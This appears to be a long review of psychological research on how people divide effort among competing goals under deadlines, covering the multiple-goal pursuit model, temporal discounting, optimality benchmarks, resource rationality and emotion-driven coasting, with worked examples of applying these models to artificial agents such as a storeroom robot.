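*The Development and Validation of a Hierarchical Multiple-Goal Pursuit Model* (2019), a University of Maryland dissertation, gives the hierarchy three levels: means, tasks and distal goals. It draws on Kruglanski and colleagues' goal systems theory. Unlike the 2010 model, it lets a person choose a "multifinal" means, which advances two tasks at once. The dissertation compares a simulation with an experiment in which participants played university advisers making schedules for hypothetical students. Participants with two tasks preferred the means that served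 both, and uncertainty may have strengthened this preference. Some participants with only one task found the same means less appealing, although it would have helped them.

Participants' choices of means also differed from the simulation in ways that suggest people may not simply pick the option with the highest expected utility at each decision, as the basic rule assumes. If so, adding a hierarchy makes the model's account of importance more complete but does not correct how it models choice.

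### Later models and tests

Ballard, Neal and two colleagues have since proposed a more general framework, the GOAL architecture, that can express several theories of goal pursuit in the same terms (*A General Architecture for Modeling the Dynamics of Goal-Directed Motivation and Decision-Making*, 2022). It lets motivation change along three gradients: the distance to the goal, the time to the deadline, and the rate of progress needed to finish on time. In the worked example, report A starts 24 pages from its goal with 30 hours left, so the required rate is 0.8 pages an hour, compared with 0.4 for report B.

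The researchers used the framework to compare six theoretical perspectives on data from three experiments and from professional basketball. People relied more on distance and the required rate than on the time left by itself. The weight they gave each gradient depended on whether they were approaching or avoiding the goal. No single earlier perspective explained all the results, so a designer who copies the MGPM should treat it as an approximation that misses some regularities in human behaviour.

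In *Building momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) had people choose repeatedly between goals that rewarded them only once they reached a set target. Participants gave too much weight to the progress they had already made, sometimes favouring a goal that was further along but less likely to succeed. A model in which progress builds up a "momentum" that adds to a goal's value explained their choices better than the alternatives.

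Aenugu and O'Doherty's result conflicts with the basic equation of the MGPM, although they did not set out to test the model. In that equation, progress lowers a goal's valence. If the goal is also less likely to succeed, its expectancy is lower too, so both factors count against the choice participants tended to make. The scheduling task may hide this tendency, because every completed timetable counts toward a goal and new students keep undoing the progress.

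*Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline* examines a simpler choice, how hard to work toward one goal. It compared models that combine progress and time left into one measure of pressure with models that keep the two separate or ignore pressure. The best model, in which progress from effort adds value under pressure, predicted 74.1 percent of choices in a first study of 30 people. This supports the MGPM's assumption that people weigh remaining work against remaining time, but it offers little evidence about how they choose between goals.

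Alister, Ballard and Herbert note in *Pursuing Multiple Goals under Time Pressure* that people appear to integrate the relevant information analytically when they have time to deliberate, but that it is unclear whether they still do so when time is short.

### What an artificial agent would need

*Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (2017), a second paper by Muraven, considers how an artificial system might select its goals. It names MGPM* as the most notable attempt to unify the psychological theories, though Muraven expects further refinements. The basic rule would take only a few lines of code, and most of the work would be in supplying its inputs.

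For each goal, an engineer would have to supply a target, a measurement of the current state in the same units, a deadline, an estimate of the time needed per unit, and a level of importance. The agent would also need a clock, a value for γ, a rule for breaking ties, and a setting for how often to recalculate. These inputs suit a storeroom robot's deliveries much better than a goal like "keep patients safe", which has no unit of progress and no moment at which the work is done. The basic model also assumes that all goals share a deadline, a restriction that Ballard, Vancouver and Neal set out to remove.

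The units need care because they can change the robot's priorities. Suppose the robot has four shelves to restock and each holds 20 items. If the engineer counts items instead of shelves, the discrepancy rises from 4 to 80, and the valence becomes 20 times as large. The total time required doesn't change, since each item takes a twentieth as long as a shelf. The robot will now put restocking far ahead of deliveries unless the engineer divides the importance of restocking by 20. People in the scheduling task never faced this problem, because both colleges had the same kind of queue.

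An engineer would also have to choose γ based on what the robot should do when it can't do everything. In the storeroom example from the first section, the robot has six hours left for three deliveries and six shelves. An MGPM robot with equal importance for both goals and a γ of 1 would restock one shelf, make all three deliveries, and spend its last two hours on shelves. It would end the day three tasks short, like the robot that always worked on the larger discrepancy, but all three missing tasks would be shelves. Which result is better can't be determined from psychology, because it depends on whether the manager cares more about completing one job or about balance between the two.

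The time estimates could come from experience, as in the 2014 model. *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect* (2026) describes a more detailed model, which takes an engineer more work to set up. Its agent needs a set of goals, a weight for each goal, and a separate expectancy for each action, which is the chance that the action will reduce a goal's discrepancy to zero. The agent can also weight that chance by how certain it is about its current situation. With five goals, 20 actions and 100 possible situations, the engineer could have to specify up to 10,000 expectancies, unless the agent learns them.

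Importance is the hardest input to supply because the basic MGPM keeps it fixed while priorities change. If a flood doesn't change the robot's discrepancies, deadlines or time estimates, the schedule stays the same, so a fixed importance has the same weakness as a fixed objective weight. A hierarchy could help by making deliveries more important when patients' survival depends more on them, if the robot can detect that change.

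*Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) takes a related approach within multi-objective reinforcement learning. A high-level goal such as long-term survival regulates the weights of several lower-level objectives, so low energy or a higher safety risk can change the agent's priorities. The agent then picks the action with the highest weighted sum of learned values, one for each objective. Because these values are learned, the engineer does not have to specify a separate expectancy for every goal and action, but somebody still has to choose the high-level goal and decide which situations threaten it.

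## How deadlines change priorities

In the basic MGPM, a deadline affects a goal only through expectancy. Less time makes success look less likely, so bringing a deadline forward makes the goal less attractive. But people often work harder on something when it is due soon. Experiments like the college scheduling task couldn't expose this problem, because both goals had the same deadline.

Suppose a writer has two new reports to finish, each ten pages long at an hour a page. Report A is due in 40 hours and report B in 12, so the writer can finish both by starting with B. With γ at 0.5 as before, expectancy is almost 1 for A and 0.73 for B. The products are 10.0 and 7.3, so under the basic rule the writer starts with A. Each hour spent on A then lowers B's expectancy. The writer finishes A 30 hours early but has only two hours left for B, which ends up eight pages short.

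Ballard and colleagues tried to fix this in 2018. They cite two lines of research, on urgency and on delay, in which nearer deadlines motivate people more. In the research on urgency, a 1967 experiment found that people with just enough time for a set of addition problems worked faster than people with far too much, and a 1975 field study found that logging crews exerted more effort under time pressure. In the research on delay, children and adults rated rewards available at once, in a day, in a week or in three weeks, and found them less attractive the longer the delay.

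### Temporal motivation theory

Psychologists call this effect of delay temporal discounting. Temporal motivation theory, which Steel and König set out in *Integrating Theories of Motivation* in 2006, combines it with expectancy and value. In simplified form:

Utility = (expectancy × value) / (Z + Γ × delay)

The delay is the time until the outcome, and Γ is the person's sensitivity to delay. Z is a constant that keeps utility finite when the delay is zero. The full theory calculates gains and losses separately, because losses weigh more heavily and people may discount them at a different rate.

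Steel and König's main example is a student who puts off an essay. Suppose a good grade is certain and worth 100, and an evening with friends is worth 10 right away. Suppose also that Z and Γ are both 1 and delay is measured in days. Ninety days before the deadline, the essay's utility is 100/91, or about 1.1, so the student goes out. The essay becomes more attractive than the evening out only when fewer than nine days remain. If Γ is 2, the student waits until fewer than four and a half days remain.

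This formula's curve is a hyperbola, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. When Γ is 1, the first day of delay halves the essay's utility, while the ninetieth reduces it by about one percent. As a result, preferences can reverse over time. Someone may plan to save a bonus while it is months away, then spend it the day it arrives.

People can start a task equally late for different reasons. Steel and König imagine three students with an essay due on 15 December. One starts on 29 November and the other two on 5 December. Of the two who start later, one has little confidence and cares less about grades, while the other cares a great deal but is impulsive. Impulsive people should benefit most from dividing a project into parts with their own deadlines, because each part brings a reward closer. In another illustration, splitting a 90-day project into three parts raises the time a person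 spends working on it from 15 days to 30. These figures come from the theory, not from observations of people.

Temporal motivation theory and the MGPM each include something the other leaves out. Temporal motivation theory describes how delay changes as the deadline approaches, but not how value and expectancy change. The MGPM updates both as work proceeds but doesn't discount the future.

### Two additions to the MGPM

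Ballard and colleagues added both urgency and discounting to the MGPM. They measured urgency by time pressure, the time a goal still needs divided by the time left before its deadline. A value of 0.5 means that the work would take half the remaining time, and a value of 1 means that there is no time to spare. For goals with different deadlines, time pressure replaces the discrepancy in the formula for valence:

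V = importance × TR/TA

The second addition discounts the product of valence and expectancy:

U = (V × E) / (1 + Γ × TA)

Setting Γ to zero removes the discounting. A model can include either addition, both or neither, so there are four models to compare. The table applies them to the writer's choice. Both reports have an importance of 1, and Γ is 0.1 per hour in the models with discounting. Scores are comparable only within a row.

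| Model | Valence depends on | Discounting | Score for A (due in 40 hours) | Score for B (due in 12 hours) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic MGPM | Discrepancy | No | 10.0 | 7.3 | A |
| Discounting only | Discrepancy | Yes | 2.0 | 3.3 | B |
| Time pressure only | Time pressure | No | 0.25 | 0.61 | B |
| Both additions | Time pressure | Yes | 0.05 | 0.28 | B |

With both additions, the writer finishes B two hours early and then finishes A with 20 hours to spare.

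If two goals share a deadline, the discounting term divides both scores by the same number, so it doesn't change which is higher. An early version of the 2010 model included discounting, but its builders removed it because they didn't need it to explain goals with a shared deadline and couldn't use such goals to test it.

### The farm experiments

To test the four models, Ballard and colleagues had students manage two crops in a computer simulation. Each crop had to be taller than 180 cm at the end of its growing season, and the student could irrigate only one crop each week. The control crop always started at 90 cm and had a 30-week season. It grew by an average of 6 cm in weeks when it was irrigated and 0 cm in weeks when it wasn't. The researchers varied the properties of the other crop, the test crop.

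When one crop's season ended before the other's, a new crop replaced it. Otherwise, students would have had a good reason to start with the crop with the shorter season, since they could give the other their full attention afterwards. The analysis covered only choices made before either crop reached its target or deadline.

The first experiment, with 48 participants, varied the length of the test crop's season (10 to 50 weeks) and its starting distance from the target (30 to 150 cm). When the distance was short, participants irrigated the test crop more often if its season was shorter. This preference weakened as the distance grew, and at 150 cm it reversed slightly. The test crop grew about 6 cm per irrigation, so ten weeks of constant irrigation would add only about 60 cm, and participants had probably given up on a target they couldn't reach.

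A shorter season increases time pressure and also reduces discounting, so this experiment couldn't separate the two effects. The second experiment, with 36 participants, kept the test crop's initial time pressure at 1 by adjusting the crop's growth rate. A crop with 90 cm to grow gained an average of 18 cm per irrigation if its season lasted ten weeks, and 6 cm if it lasted 30. Participants still clearly favoured the test crop when its deadline was nearer, and they slightly favoured it when it had further to grow.

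Ballard and colleagues consider this strong evidence for discounting. However, the crops with shorter seasons also grew more with each irrigation, so participants may have preferred them because their progress was faster.

The third experiment, with 42 participants, varied deadline and time pressure independently and kept the starting distance at 90 cm. Time pressure ranged from 0.25 to 4. At short deadlines, participants irrigated the test crop most often when time pressure was moderate and less often when it was very low or very high. In the model, this happens because very low time pressure creates too little urgency and very high time pressure leaves too little hope of reaching the goal. At longer deadlines, participants irrigated the test crop less overall, and how often they did so varied less with time pressure.

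This experiment also shows that a liking for fast growth, the alternative explanation for the second experiment's results, can't explain the whole pattern. For any given deadline, the crops with the lowest time pressure grew fastest, but participants didn't favour them most. A liking for fast growth may still have contributed to the preference for shorter deadlines.

The fourth experiment, with 52 participants, varied deadline, distance and time pressure at three levels each. Participants again favoured nearer deadlines, and greater distance again had a weak positive effect. Time pressure had no overall linear effect, but a linear test can easily miss an inverted-U relationship.

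### Which model explains the choices

Ballard and colleagues fitted each model to the choices of all 178 participants together. They compared the models using WAIC, which estimates how badly a model would predict new data, so lower is better. The model with both discounting and time pressure scored about 205,800, compared with 215,400 for the basic MGPM. The model with only discounting scored about 210,500, and the one with only time pressure scored about 210,900.

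The model with both additions also best described 123 participants, or 69 percent. The model with discounting alone was best for 25 participants, and the other two models were best for 15 each. Sixteen of those 25 took part in the second experiment, where constant time pressure made the two discounting models hard to tell apart.

The basic MGPM was bound to do badly here, since it has no mechanism that makes a nearer deadline more attractive. The model that combined both additions also beat the models with only one, which is more informative. But the comparison covered only four closely related models, and Ballard and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler explanation may exist.

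The results also don't establish how strongly people discount. Before fitting the model, the researchers assumed that the typical value of Γ was very close to 1, with time measured in weeks. This assumption was so narrow that the data could hardly have changed it, and the estimate after fitting was practically the same. Anyone who uses the formula will have to find a value of Γ some other way.

In the GOAL results of Ballard and colleagues, the required rate of progress mattered more than the time left. Time pressure is the required rate multiplied by the time each unit of progress takes, so these results support an effect of time pressure more than a separate effect of the deadline.

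People may also simplify the calculation when they have to choose quickly. Alister and colleagues limited how long participants could deliberate in a game with several competing goals. Most participants then switched to a simple rule based on deadlines and neglected other relevant information.

### Using time pressure in an artificial agent

Time pressure would solve one problem with the basic MGPM in an artificial agent. Time pressure is a ratio of two times, so the storeroom robot's priorities would no longer depend on whether the engineer counts shelves or items.

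The ratio causes a different problem just before a deadline, because it grows without limit as time runs out while the S-shaped expectancy curve never reaches zero. Suppose report B needed ten hours of work and had only one hour left. With both additions and the same settings as in the table, B would score 0.10 and A would score 0.05, so the writer would spend that hour on a report they couldn't finish. Raising γ from 0.5 to 1 would cut B's score to about 0.001, and the writer would choose A. An engineer would have to check such cases or cap the ratio.

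Discounting is less worth copying in an AI agent. Ballard and colleagues describe an employee who writes weekly client briefs and a more important year-end report. Discounting can lead the employee to neglect the report because the briefs are always due sooner. The researchers suggest setting intermediate deadlines for the report or reserving time for it, such as two hours every morning. An engineer could avoid this source of neglect by setting Γ to zero and keeping the time-pressure term.

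### Working harder toward one goal

A deadline can also change how much effort people put into a single goal. Pisauro and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline*, using a task in which physical effort moved people toward a goal. Participants had eight trials to reach each goal, and on each trial they chose between an easier option that paid more coins and a harder option that paid fewer coins but made more progress. If they missed the goal, they lost all the coins they had collected for it.

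In the first two studies, participants squeezed a hand grip, choosing between an easier option that required 20 or 35 percent of their maximum force and a harder one that required 50 or 70 percent. Reaching a goal took an average of about 42.5 percent of maximum force per trial, so participants couldn't succeed by always choosing the easier option. The first study tested 30 people in a brain scanner, and the second repeated the task with 15 people in a laboratory. In the third, 40 people clicked a mouse button online instead of squeezing a grip. The fourth, with 30 people online, required no physical effort, so participants chose between more progress and more coins.

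Participants reached 65.8 percent of their goals in the first study, 70.4 percent in the second and 62.1 percent in the third. Pisauro and colleagues defined pressure as the fraction of the work left divided by the number of trials left. In all three studies, higher pressure made participants more likely to choose the harder option. In the first two, the progress produced by a given effort also varied unpredictably, and participants chose the harder option more often after an effort produced less progress than expected.

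Before the main task, participants in these three studies also made 30 separate choices between levels of effort and reward, with no goal to reach. In the first study, effort put people off when there was no goal but attracted them when there was one. A standard model in which effort reduces the value of a reward gave a similar result. The strength of that reduction was above zero for every participant when there was no goal, and zero for all but one when there was a goal.

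In the model that best explained the main task, an option's value is its reward plus an amount that depends on pressure and effort:

value = reward + γ × pressure × effort

Here γ measures a person's sensitivity to pressure, not the time sensitivity of the MGPM. Suppose γ is 1 and effort is a percentage of maximum force. The easier option pays seven coins for 20 percent effort, and the harder one pays one coin for 70 percent. On the first trial, all the work and eight trials remain, so pressure is 1/8, or 0.125. The easier option is worth 7 + 0.125 × 20 = 9.5 and the harder one 1 + 0.125 × 70 = 9.75, so the person slightly prefers the harder one. If three quarters of the work still remains on the fifth trial, with four trials left, pressure is 0.19. The harder option is then worth about 14.1 and the easier one 10.8. Once the person reaches the goal, pressure is no longer positive, so the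 easier option is worth more.

People seem to have wanted the progress and accepted the effort as a means of getting it. The harder option protected the coins they had already collected, and in the second-best model, pressure made people doubt they would receive their reward. In the fourth study, people responded to pressure in much the same way without any physical effort. These results don't show that people came to enjoy effort, and Pisauro and colleagues leave open whether people valued the effort itself.

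People who chose the harder option more often on the first trial tended to reach their goals sooner. In the third study, people who reported more fatigue in daily life were less sensitive to pressure, though this result comes from a single questionnaire and needs replication.

Brain scans showed that activity in the midcingulate cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobe) and the putamen (deep inside the brain) varied with pressure while people were choosing. The putamen also responded to effort, whether or not people still had a goal to reach. In the anterior cingulate cortex, near the midcingulate, different parts responded to effort in each case.

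### How the two sets of experiments fit together

In both sets of experiments, the best model included the ratio of work left to time left, which suggests that people respond to this ratio. But students who irrigated one crop gave up a week of irrigation for the other, whereas participants who squeezed harder gave up coins and comfort while pursuing the same goal. Someone with two deadlines could both switch goals and work harder, but neither task measured the two responses together.

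The grip experiments can't confirm that people discount distant deadlines. Every goal had the same eight-trial limit, so participants never chose between a nearer deadline and a later one.

The two models also differ at very high pressure. In the farm task, participants at short deadlines turned away from a crop when time pressure became too great. The formula for the grip task has no such limit. If a person has one trial left and 60 percent of the work still to do, pressure is 0.6, so the harder option is worth 43 and the easier one 19. But a squeeze at 70 percent of maximum force completes only about a fifth of the work, so the person will miss the goal and lose the coins whichever option they choose. Pisauro and colleagues note that the goals in their task were relatively easy to reach and that they didn't study what happens once a goal becomes unachievable. An agent that used their formula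 would need a separate estimate of its chance of success, which the MGPM already includes as expectancy.

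## How far people fall short of the best allocation

The experiments on competing goals show how people divide their time, but a designer who wants to copy this behavior also needs to know whether people divide it well. Muraven's proposal assumes that they do. One way to test this is to calculate the best choice at each step of a task and compare it with what people choose.

### Working back from the deadline

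Dynamic programming is a mathematical method for finding the best choice. It starts at the deadline, when only the goals the person has reached count, and works backwards one step at a time. *Departures From Optimality When Pursuing Multiple Approach or Avoidance Goals*, a 2016 study by Ballard, Yeo, Neal and Farrell, illustrates it with a consultant who has two projects. Each week the consultant prioritizes one project and has a 0.8 chance of completing its next task. The chance of completing a task on the other project is 0.3, since a colleague might help with it. Each finished project is worth 1.

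Suppose two weeks remain. Project A needs only its report, while project B needs a data analysis and then a report. The calculation begins with the last week. If A is complete by then and B needs only its report, the consultant should work on B, and the expected number of finished projects is 1.8. If both still need a report, the expected number is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. The table shows the four situations the consultant could be in after the first week and the probability of each.

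| Progress in the first week | Expected projects with one week left | Chance if A has priority | Chance if B has priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both | 1.8 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| On A only | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| On B only | 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| On neither | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Multiplying each expected number by its chance and adding the results gives 1.17 projects if A has priority in the first week and 1.22 if B does. The consultant should therefore start with B, even though A is the only project they could finish that week.

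Starting with B is also riskier. It raises the chance of finishing both projects from 21 to 33 percent, but also the chance of finishing neither from 4 to 11 percent.

### Goals to reach and losses to avoid

Ballard, Yeo, Neal and Farrell compared this kind of benchmark with the choices of 20 people. Participants tried to finish each trial with at least ten blue points and ten green points. Every choice gave them an 80 percent chance of success on one colour and a separate 20 percent chance on the other. The researchers told participants these odds so that ignorance could not explain their mistakes.

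In half the conditions, participants started with too few points, had to gain more, and earned three pence for each goal they reached. In the other half, they started with more than enough points, had to avoid losing too many, and lost three pence for each goal they failed. The trials also varied in how far apart the two scores were at the start and in the chance of reaching both goals, which ranged from about 95 percent to about 5 percent. The best choice is generally the goal in the worse position when both are within easy reach, and the goal in the better position when reaching both is unlikely.

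Each participant made about 2,500 choices. The analysis covered the 28,165 choices in which one goal was further behind and neither was yet settled. Participants prioritized the goal that was further behind about 45 percent of the time when they were trying to gain points and about 65 percent of the time when they were trying not to lose them.

Participants who were gaining points favoured the better-placed goal too much compared with the benchmark. The statistical results imply that their odds of choosing the worse-placed goal were only about 40 percent of the benchmark's. Participants who were avoiding losses favoured the worse-placed goal slightly too much, with odds about 20 percent higher than the benchmark's. Because there were so few participants, the second result is less certain than the first.

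The researchers had used prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, to predict both departures. According to this theory, people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. For example, most people prefer a health programme that will certainly save 200 of 600 people to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same programmes are described by the number of deaths, most people prefer the gamble. In the points task, favouring the better-placed goal is the safer choice because it makes reaching at least one goal more likely.

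Other explanations fit the results too. People may consider avoidance goals more important, or misjudge their chances of reaching both goals. They may also perceive time differently when they face a loss. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these possibilities.

It also measured how often people departed from the best choice, which can exaggerate how much the departures matter. In the consultant's case, starting with the wrong project lowers the average number of finished projects by only 0.05.

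The benchmark also depends on what people value. In a later experiment with 81 students, *Quantifying the psychological value of goal achievement* used the same odds but varied the payment for reaching only one goal. Reaching both always paid $10, but some students could earn the same amount by reaching just one. When gaining points, these students still behaved as if reaching one goal was worth only about 60 percent as much as reaching both. When they were avoiding losses, the figure was about 40 percent.

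These students gave up some of their chance of being paid in order to reach both goals. That is a mistake if only the money counts, but may not be if they also cared about reaching the goals. Their choice also complicates the prospect theory explanation, because people who put so little value on a single goal should be more willing to take risks to reach both.

### Making the best use of limited attention

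The benchmark treats thinking as free. Resource rationality is a standard that counts its cost, and asks how well people use the limited time, attention and planning ability they have. The best strategy by this standard is the one with the highest value of:

expected value of the result − expected cost of the thinking

Suppose each finished project is worth £1,000 to the consultant. Working through the table raises the expected number of finished projects by 0.05, which is worth £50, compared with just starting on A. If the calculation would take £80 of the consultant's time, the resource-rational choice is to skip it and start on A.

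*Resource-rational models of human goal pursuit* (Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with a simulated farm on an alien planet. Participants had ten rounds to bring five measures of the farm close to target values by adjusting four resources, each of which could affect several measures. The screen showed the current values and all the causal links. The score combined the final distance from the target with a small penalty for using resources, so lower scores were better. Of 180 people recruited online, 111 passed the attention checks and reported no trouble understanding the task.

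People's median score was 116.0, where lower is better, compared with 4.7 for the optimal strategy, which works back from the last round. Their score was more than 24 times the optimal one, but that ratio understates how well they did. A strategy of never using any resources had a median score of about 515, so people closed more than three quarters of the gap between doing nothing and doing as well as possible.

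The researchers then compared seven models of how people chose. In the limited-planning model, a person sees every causal link but looks only one round ahead. In the limited-attention model, a person plans all ten rounds but ignores the links that matter least. Two other models combined both limits, and the remaining three were the optimal strategy and two simple baselines.

The limited-planning model best described an estimated 36 percent of people, and the limited-attention model 27 percent. The two models with both limits accounted for another 29 percent. The optimal strategy accounted for less than 1 percent and was not the best fit for any participant. The order of the top two models is uncertain, because in a simple count limited attention was the best fit for 35 participants and limited planning for 33.

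People's behaviour also showed both kinds of limit. They typically adjusted two resources at a time, while the optimal strategy adjusted all four. The size of their adjustments also varied much more from round to round than the optimal strategy's, as expected of people who don't plan far ahead. But people did no better in the situations that the model with both limits had predicted would be easier.

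These results are good evidence that people simplify the task, but weaker evidence that they simplify it in the best way. Prystawski and colleagues estimated how burdensome attention was for each participant from that participant's choices, instead of measuring it separately. If the estimated burden is high enough, a poor decision can look like a sensible way to save effort. *Departures From Optimality* raises the same difficulty, noting that decades of research have not produced a satisfactory measure of how much information a person can process.

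### When a shortcut helps

An earlier version of the farm task suggests that one human limit can partly make up for another. In *Testing Computational Models of Goal Pursuit*, Mohnert, Tošić and Lieder (2019) gave 215 people 20 rounds to reach a target. They designed some situations so that a model that looked one round ahead and considered every measure would end up further from the target than it started. People did much better than that model in these situations. Of the 88 people who faced them, 69 were best fit by a version that looked one round ahead but ignored some of the measures, possibly because ignoring those measures kept it from following misleading short-term gains.

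The models left much of people's behaviour unexplained, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it is a reason to be cautious about copying some human rules without the others. An agent with a person's short planning horizon and a computer's complete attention might perform worse than either a person or a computer.

The momentum that Aenugu and O'Doherty found in people's choices may be another useful shortcut. Their participants, who were collecting sets of tokens, completed fewer sets than an agent that estimated how soon it could finish each one. The difference was large when one kind of token had an 80 percent chance of appearing and the others 20 percent, but not statistically significant when the chances were 60 and 40. Telling participants the two percentages, without saying which token was more likely to appear, reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

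Aenugu and O'Doherty then simulated other versions of the task. When the odds drifted gradually, an agent that relied on momentum did almost as well as the one that planned ahead, without having to project each goal into the future. It did worse than the planning agent when the odds suddenly reversed. The momentum rule therefore seems reasonable for a storeroom where demand changes slowly, but a poor choice for a storeroom that a flood might cut off.

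### Which limits an artificial agent shares

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) argues that much of human intelligence is a response to limited time, limited computation and the inability to copy thoughts from one brain to another. Machines need not share these limits. For example, computers can solve a Rubik's Cube from any position in 20 moves or fewer, using an enormous table of stored solutions. The fastest human solvers use methods that take about 50 moves but fit in a short booklet. These methods rely on subgoals, such as completing one side first.

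Griffiths concludes that subgoals are a consequence of limited computation, and a system with enough computation could plan all the way to the final goal. If so, an artificial agent may not need all the lower levels of a human goal hierarchy. Subgoals may still be useful to the people who supervise it. Griffiths notes that Go experts have found some of AI systems' moves alien because they could not identify the goals behind them.

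The storeroom robot from the first section has little need for human shortcuts. It has at most six deliveries, four shelves and ten hours, so a computer can evaluate all 350 combinations of remaining work and time almost instantly. Once the manager has decided what each result is worth, the robot can calculate the best schedule. Copying a person's bias toward the better-placed goal would make that schedule worse.

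Larger problems are different because artificial agents have limits too. Each of the consultant's projects can be in four states, so two projects have 16 combinations, but ten have more than a million. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that any real agent has limited information, computation and time, and has to decide how much of each to use on a decision. When language models reason step by step, the amount of text they generate before answering indicates how much computation they use. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* (2025) reports on a study in which these models generated the most text on the problems that took people longest.

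This is a good reason to give artificial agents shortcuts, but not necessarily human ones. People and language models may both need a lot of computation for the same problems without benefiting from the same shortcuts. Engineers also can't assume that an agent will manage its own effort well. *R³-Bench* (2026) found that language models struggle when several tasks share the same limited amount of computation. An engineer could use the resource-rational approach without copying people, by measuring how much the agent loses by using computation and looking for the rule that does best after subtracting that loss.

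Uncertainty about the world also limits how well an agent can allocate its effort, and more computation doesn't always remove it. In the points task, people and the benchmark both had the correct odds, but an agent at work usually has to estimate them. If the consultant's chance of progress on the project without priority is 0.1 but the agent estimates 0.3, starting with A is better by 0.07 of a project, yet an agent that plans perfectly will start with B. It will lose more than it would have gained from planning if the estimate had been right.

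## Emotion as a signal that changes priorities

A planner that misjudges how fast its work will go can do worse than a simple rule. People often misjudge this too, but they usually notice when work is going badly because it feels bad. Several psychologists have argued that such feelings are useful because they lead people to put more effort into a goal that is falling behind and less into one that is going well.

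### A feedback loop for speed

Carver and Scheier proposed that people have a second feedback loop alongside the one that compares the current state with the goal. The second loop senses how fast the gap is closing and compares this speed with the speed the person expects or intends. If v is the actual speed and v* the expected speed, the result of the comparison is

v − v*

When the result is negative, the person feels bad and puts more effort into the goal. When it is positive, the person feels good and eases off, which psychologists call coasting.

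Suppose a translator has 40 pages to finish in ten days and expects to do four a day. If she does two on the first day, the gap shrinks from 40 pages to 38, but she feels bad because she did two fewer than expected (v − v* = −2). If she does six, she feels good, although she still has 34 pages to go. In this theory, feelings depend on speed, so someone far from a goal can feel better about it than someone who has almost reached it but is stuck.

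Coasting is useful if the translation is not her only goal. After three days at six pages a day, she has 22 pages left and seven days to finish them, so she needs to translate only 3.1 pages a day. Slowing to that pace frees nearly half of her working time for something else, and she still finishes on time.

The calculation resembles the one for time pressure. If the translator expects to continue at her current speed, time pressure equals the required speed divided by the actual speed, or 3.1/6 = 0.52. When the expected speed is also the required speed, progress feels good exactly when time pressure is below 1. But people can expect more of themselves than a deadline requires. If the translator had hoped for eight pages a day, six would disappoint her, and she would work harder even though she was already ahead of schedule.

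### Emotion as an interrupt

The idea that emotion redirects effort between goals is older than the second loop. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) assumed that the central nervous system processes information one thing at a time. Because an organism also has many needs and faces threats and opportunities it can't predict, Simon argued that it requires two mechanisms. One ends work on a goal so that no goal monopolizes the processor. The other interrupts work when a more urgent need arises, and has the properties people usually ascribe to emotion. For example, a cook who smells smoke from the next room stops cooking without first comparing the importance of the meal and the possible fire.

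Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) later grouped their own theory with Simon's as a conflict theory, in which emotions arise when something interrupts a person's goals or brings them into conflict.

An interrupt saves computation. The MGPM recalculates the priority of every goal at each step, so it detects an emergency as soon as the emergency affects one of its inputs. That may take too much computation for an agent with many goals. The agent could instead work on one goal while a lightweight monitor checks for a few danger signs, and recalculate only when the monitor detects one. The engineer then has to decide which signs count, and a monitor set to detect sudden events can miss a goal that falls behind a little each day.

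In 2003 Carver combined the two ideas. *Pushing and Coasting in Dynamic Goal Pursuit* (Fulford, Johnson and colleagues, 2010), which Carver co-wrote, summarises the result. A bad feeling about a goal signals that the goal needs higher priority, as Simon's theory implies, even if the person was working on something else. A good feeling signals that the goal can have lower priority for now, so the person can ease off, or coast, and attend to other goals that need it. Carver did not claim that people shift their effort deliberately or that they can't resist doing so. Coasting helps people do well enough on all their goals together, which Simon called satisficing, although it isn't the best policy for the goal that is going well.

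### Do people coast?

Few dispute that people try harder when they fall behind, but Fulford and colleagues found little earlier evidence that they ease off when they are ahead. A 1991 study had found that professional basketball teams in playoffs tended to lose the game after a win. Winners may have eased off, but losers may also have tried harder.

Fulford and colleagues asked 24 people to name three goals each, such as eating two healthy meals a day or spending two hours a day on a work project. Half had bipolar disorder in remission, and half had no history of mood disorder. Three times a day for 21 days, participants rated from 0 to 4 how much effort they had put into each goal since the last report, how much closer they had come to it, and how much closer they expected to get by the next report. The researchers subtracted expected progress from actual progress and looked at how effort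 changed in the following period.

Effort fell by 0.34 points for each point by which progress exceeded expectations, and rose by 0.25 points for each point by which it fell short. Someone who expected to get "a little closer" (1) and got "a lot closer" (3) would cut their effort by about 0.7 points. People with bipolar disorder coasted less (0.19 points) than the others (0.50). Fulford and colleagues suggest that a weak tendency to coast could help explain how a success sometimes leads to mania, because effort keeps building when it should subside.

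The overall pattern has simpler explanations. If people chose their effort in each period at random, and progress depended on effort, an unusually hard-working period would bring more progress than expected and would probably be followed by less effort. An idle period would bring less progress and would probably be followed by more effort. The same correlations would appear even if effort didn't respond to progress. Daily goals cause another problem, because someone who has met a two-hour goal by midday has no reason to do more that afternoon. An ordinary loop that doesn't measure speed would stop there too. The researchers checked that the time of day didn't account for their results, but this doesn't remove either problem. They also measured progress, not feelings, so the study couldn't test whether good feelings cause coasting.

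Experiments can avoid these problems because the researchers control the feedback. *On the mechanics of goal striving*, by Thürmer, Scheier and Carver, reports two experiments in which people coasted on the goal that was going well and performed better on an alternative goal. In the first experiment, positive feedback also made people feel good. In the second, these feelings helped cause both effects. This is the most direct support for the theory, though two of the three researchers also proposed it.

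### Near and far goals

Coasting may depend on how close the goal is. Louro, Pieters and Zeelenberg (2007), in *Dynamics of multiple-goal pursuit*, tested this in a diary study and two experiments. When people were close to a goal, good feelings about their progress led them to shift effort from it to another goal, as Carver's theory predicts. When the goal was far away, good feelings increased effort toward it. Bad feelings raised effort near the goal and lowered it far from the goal.

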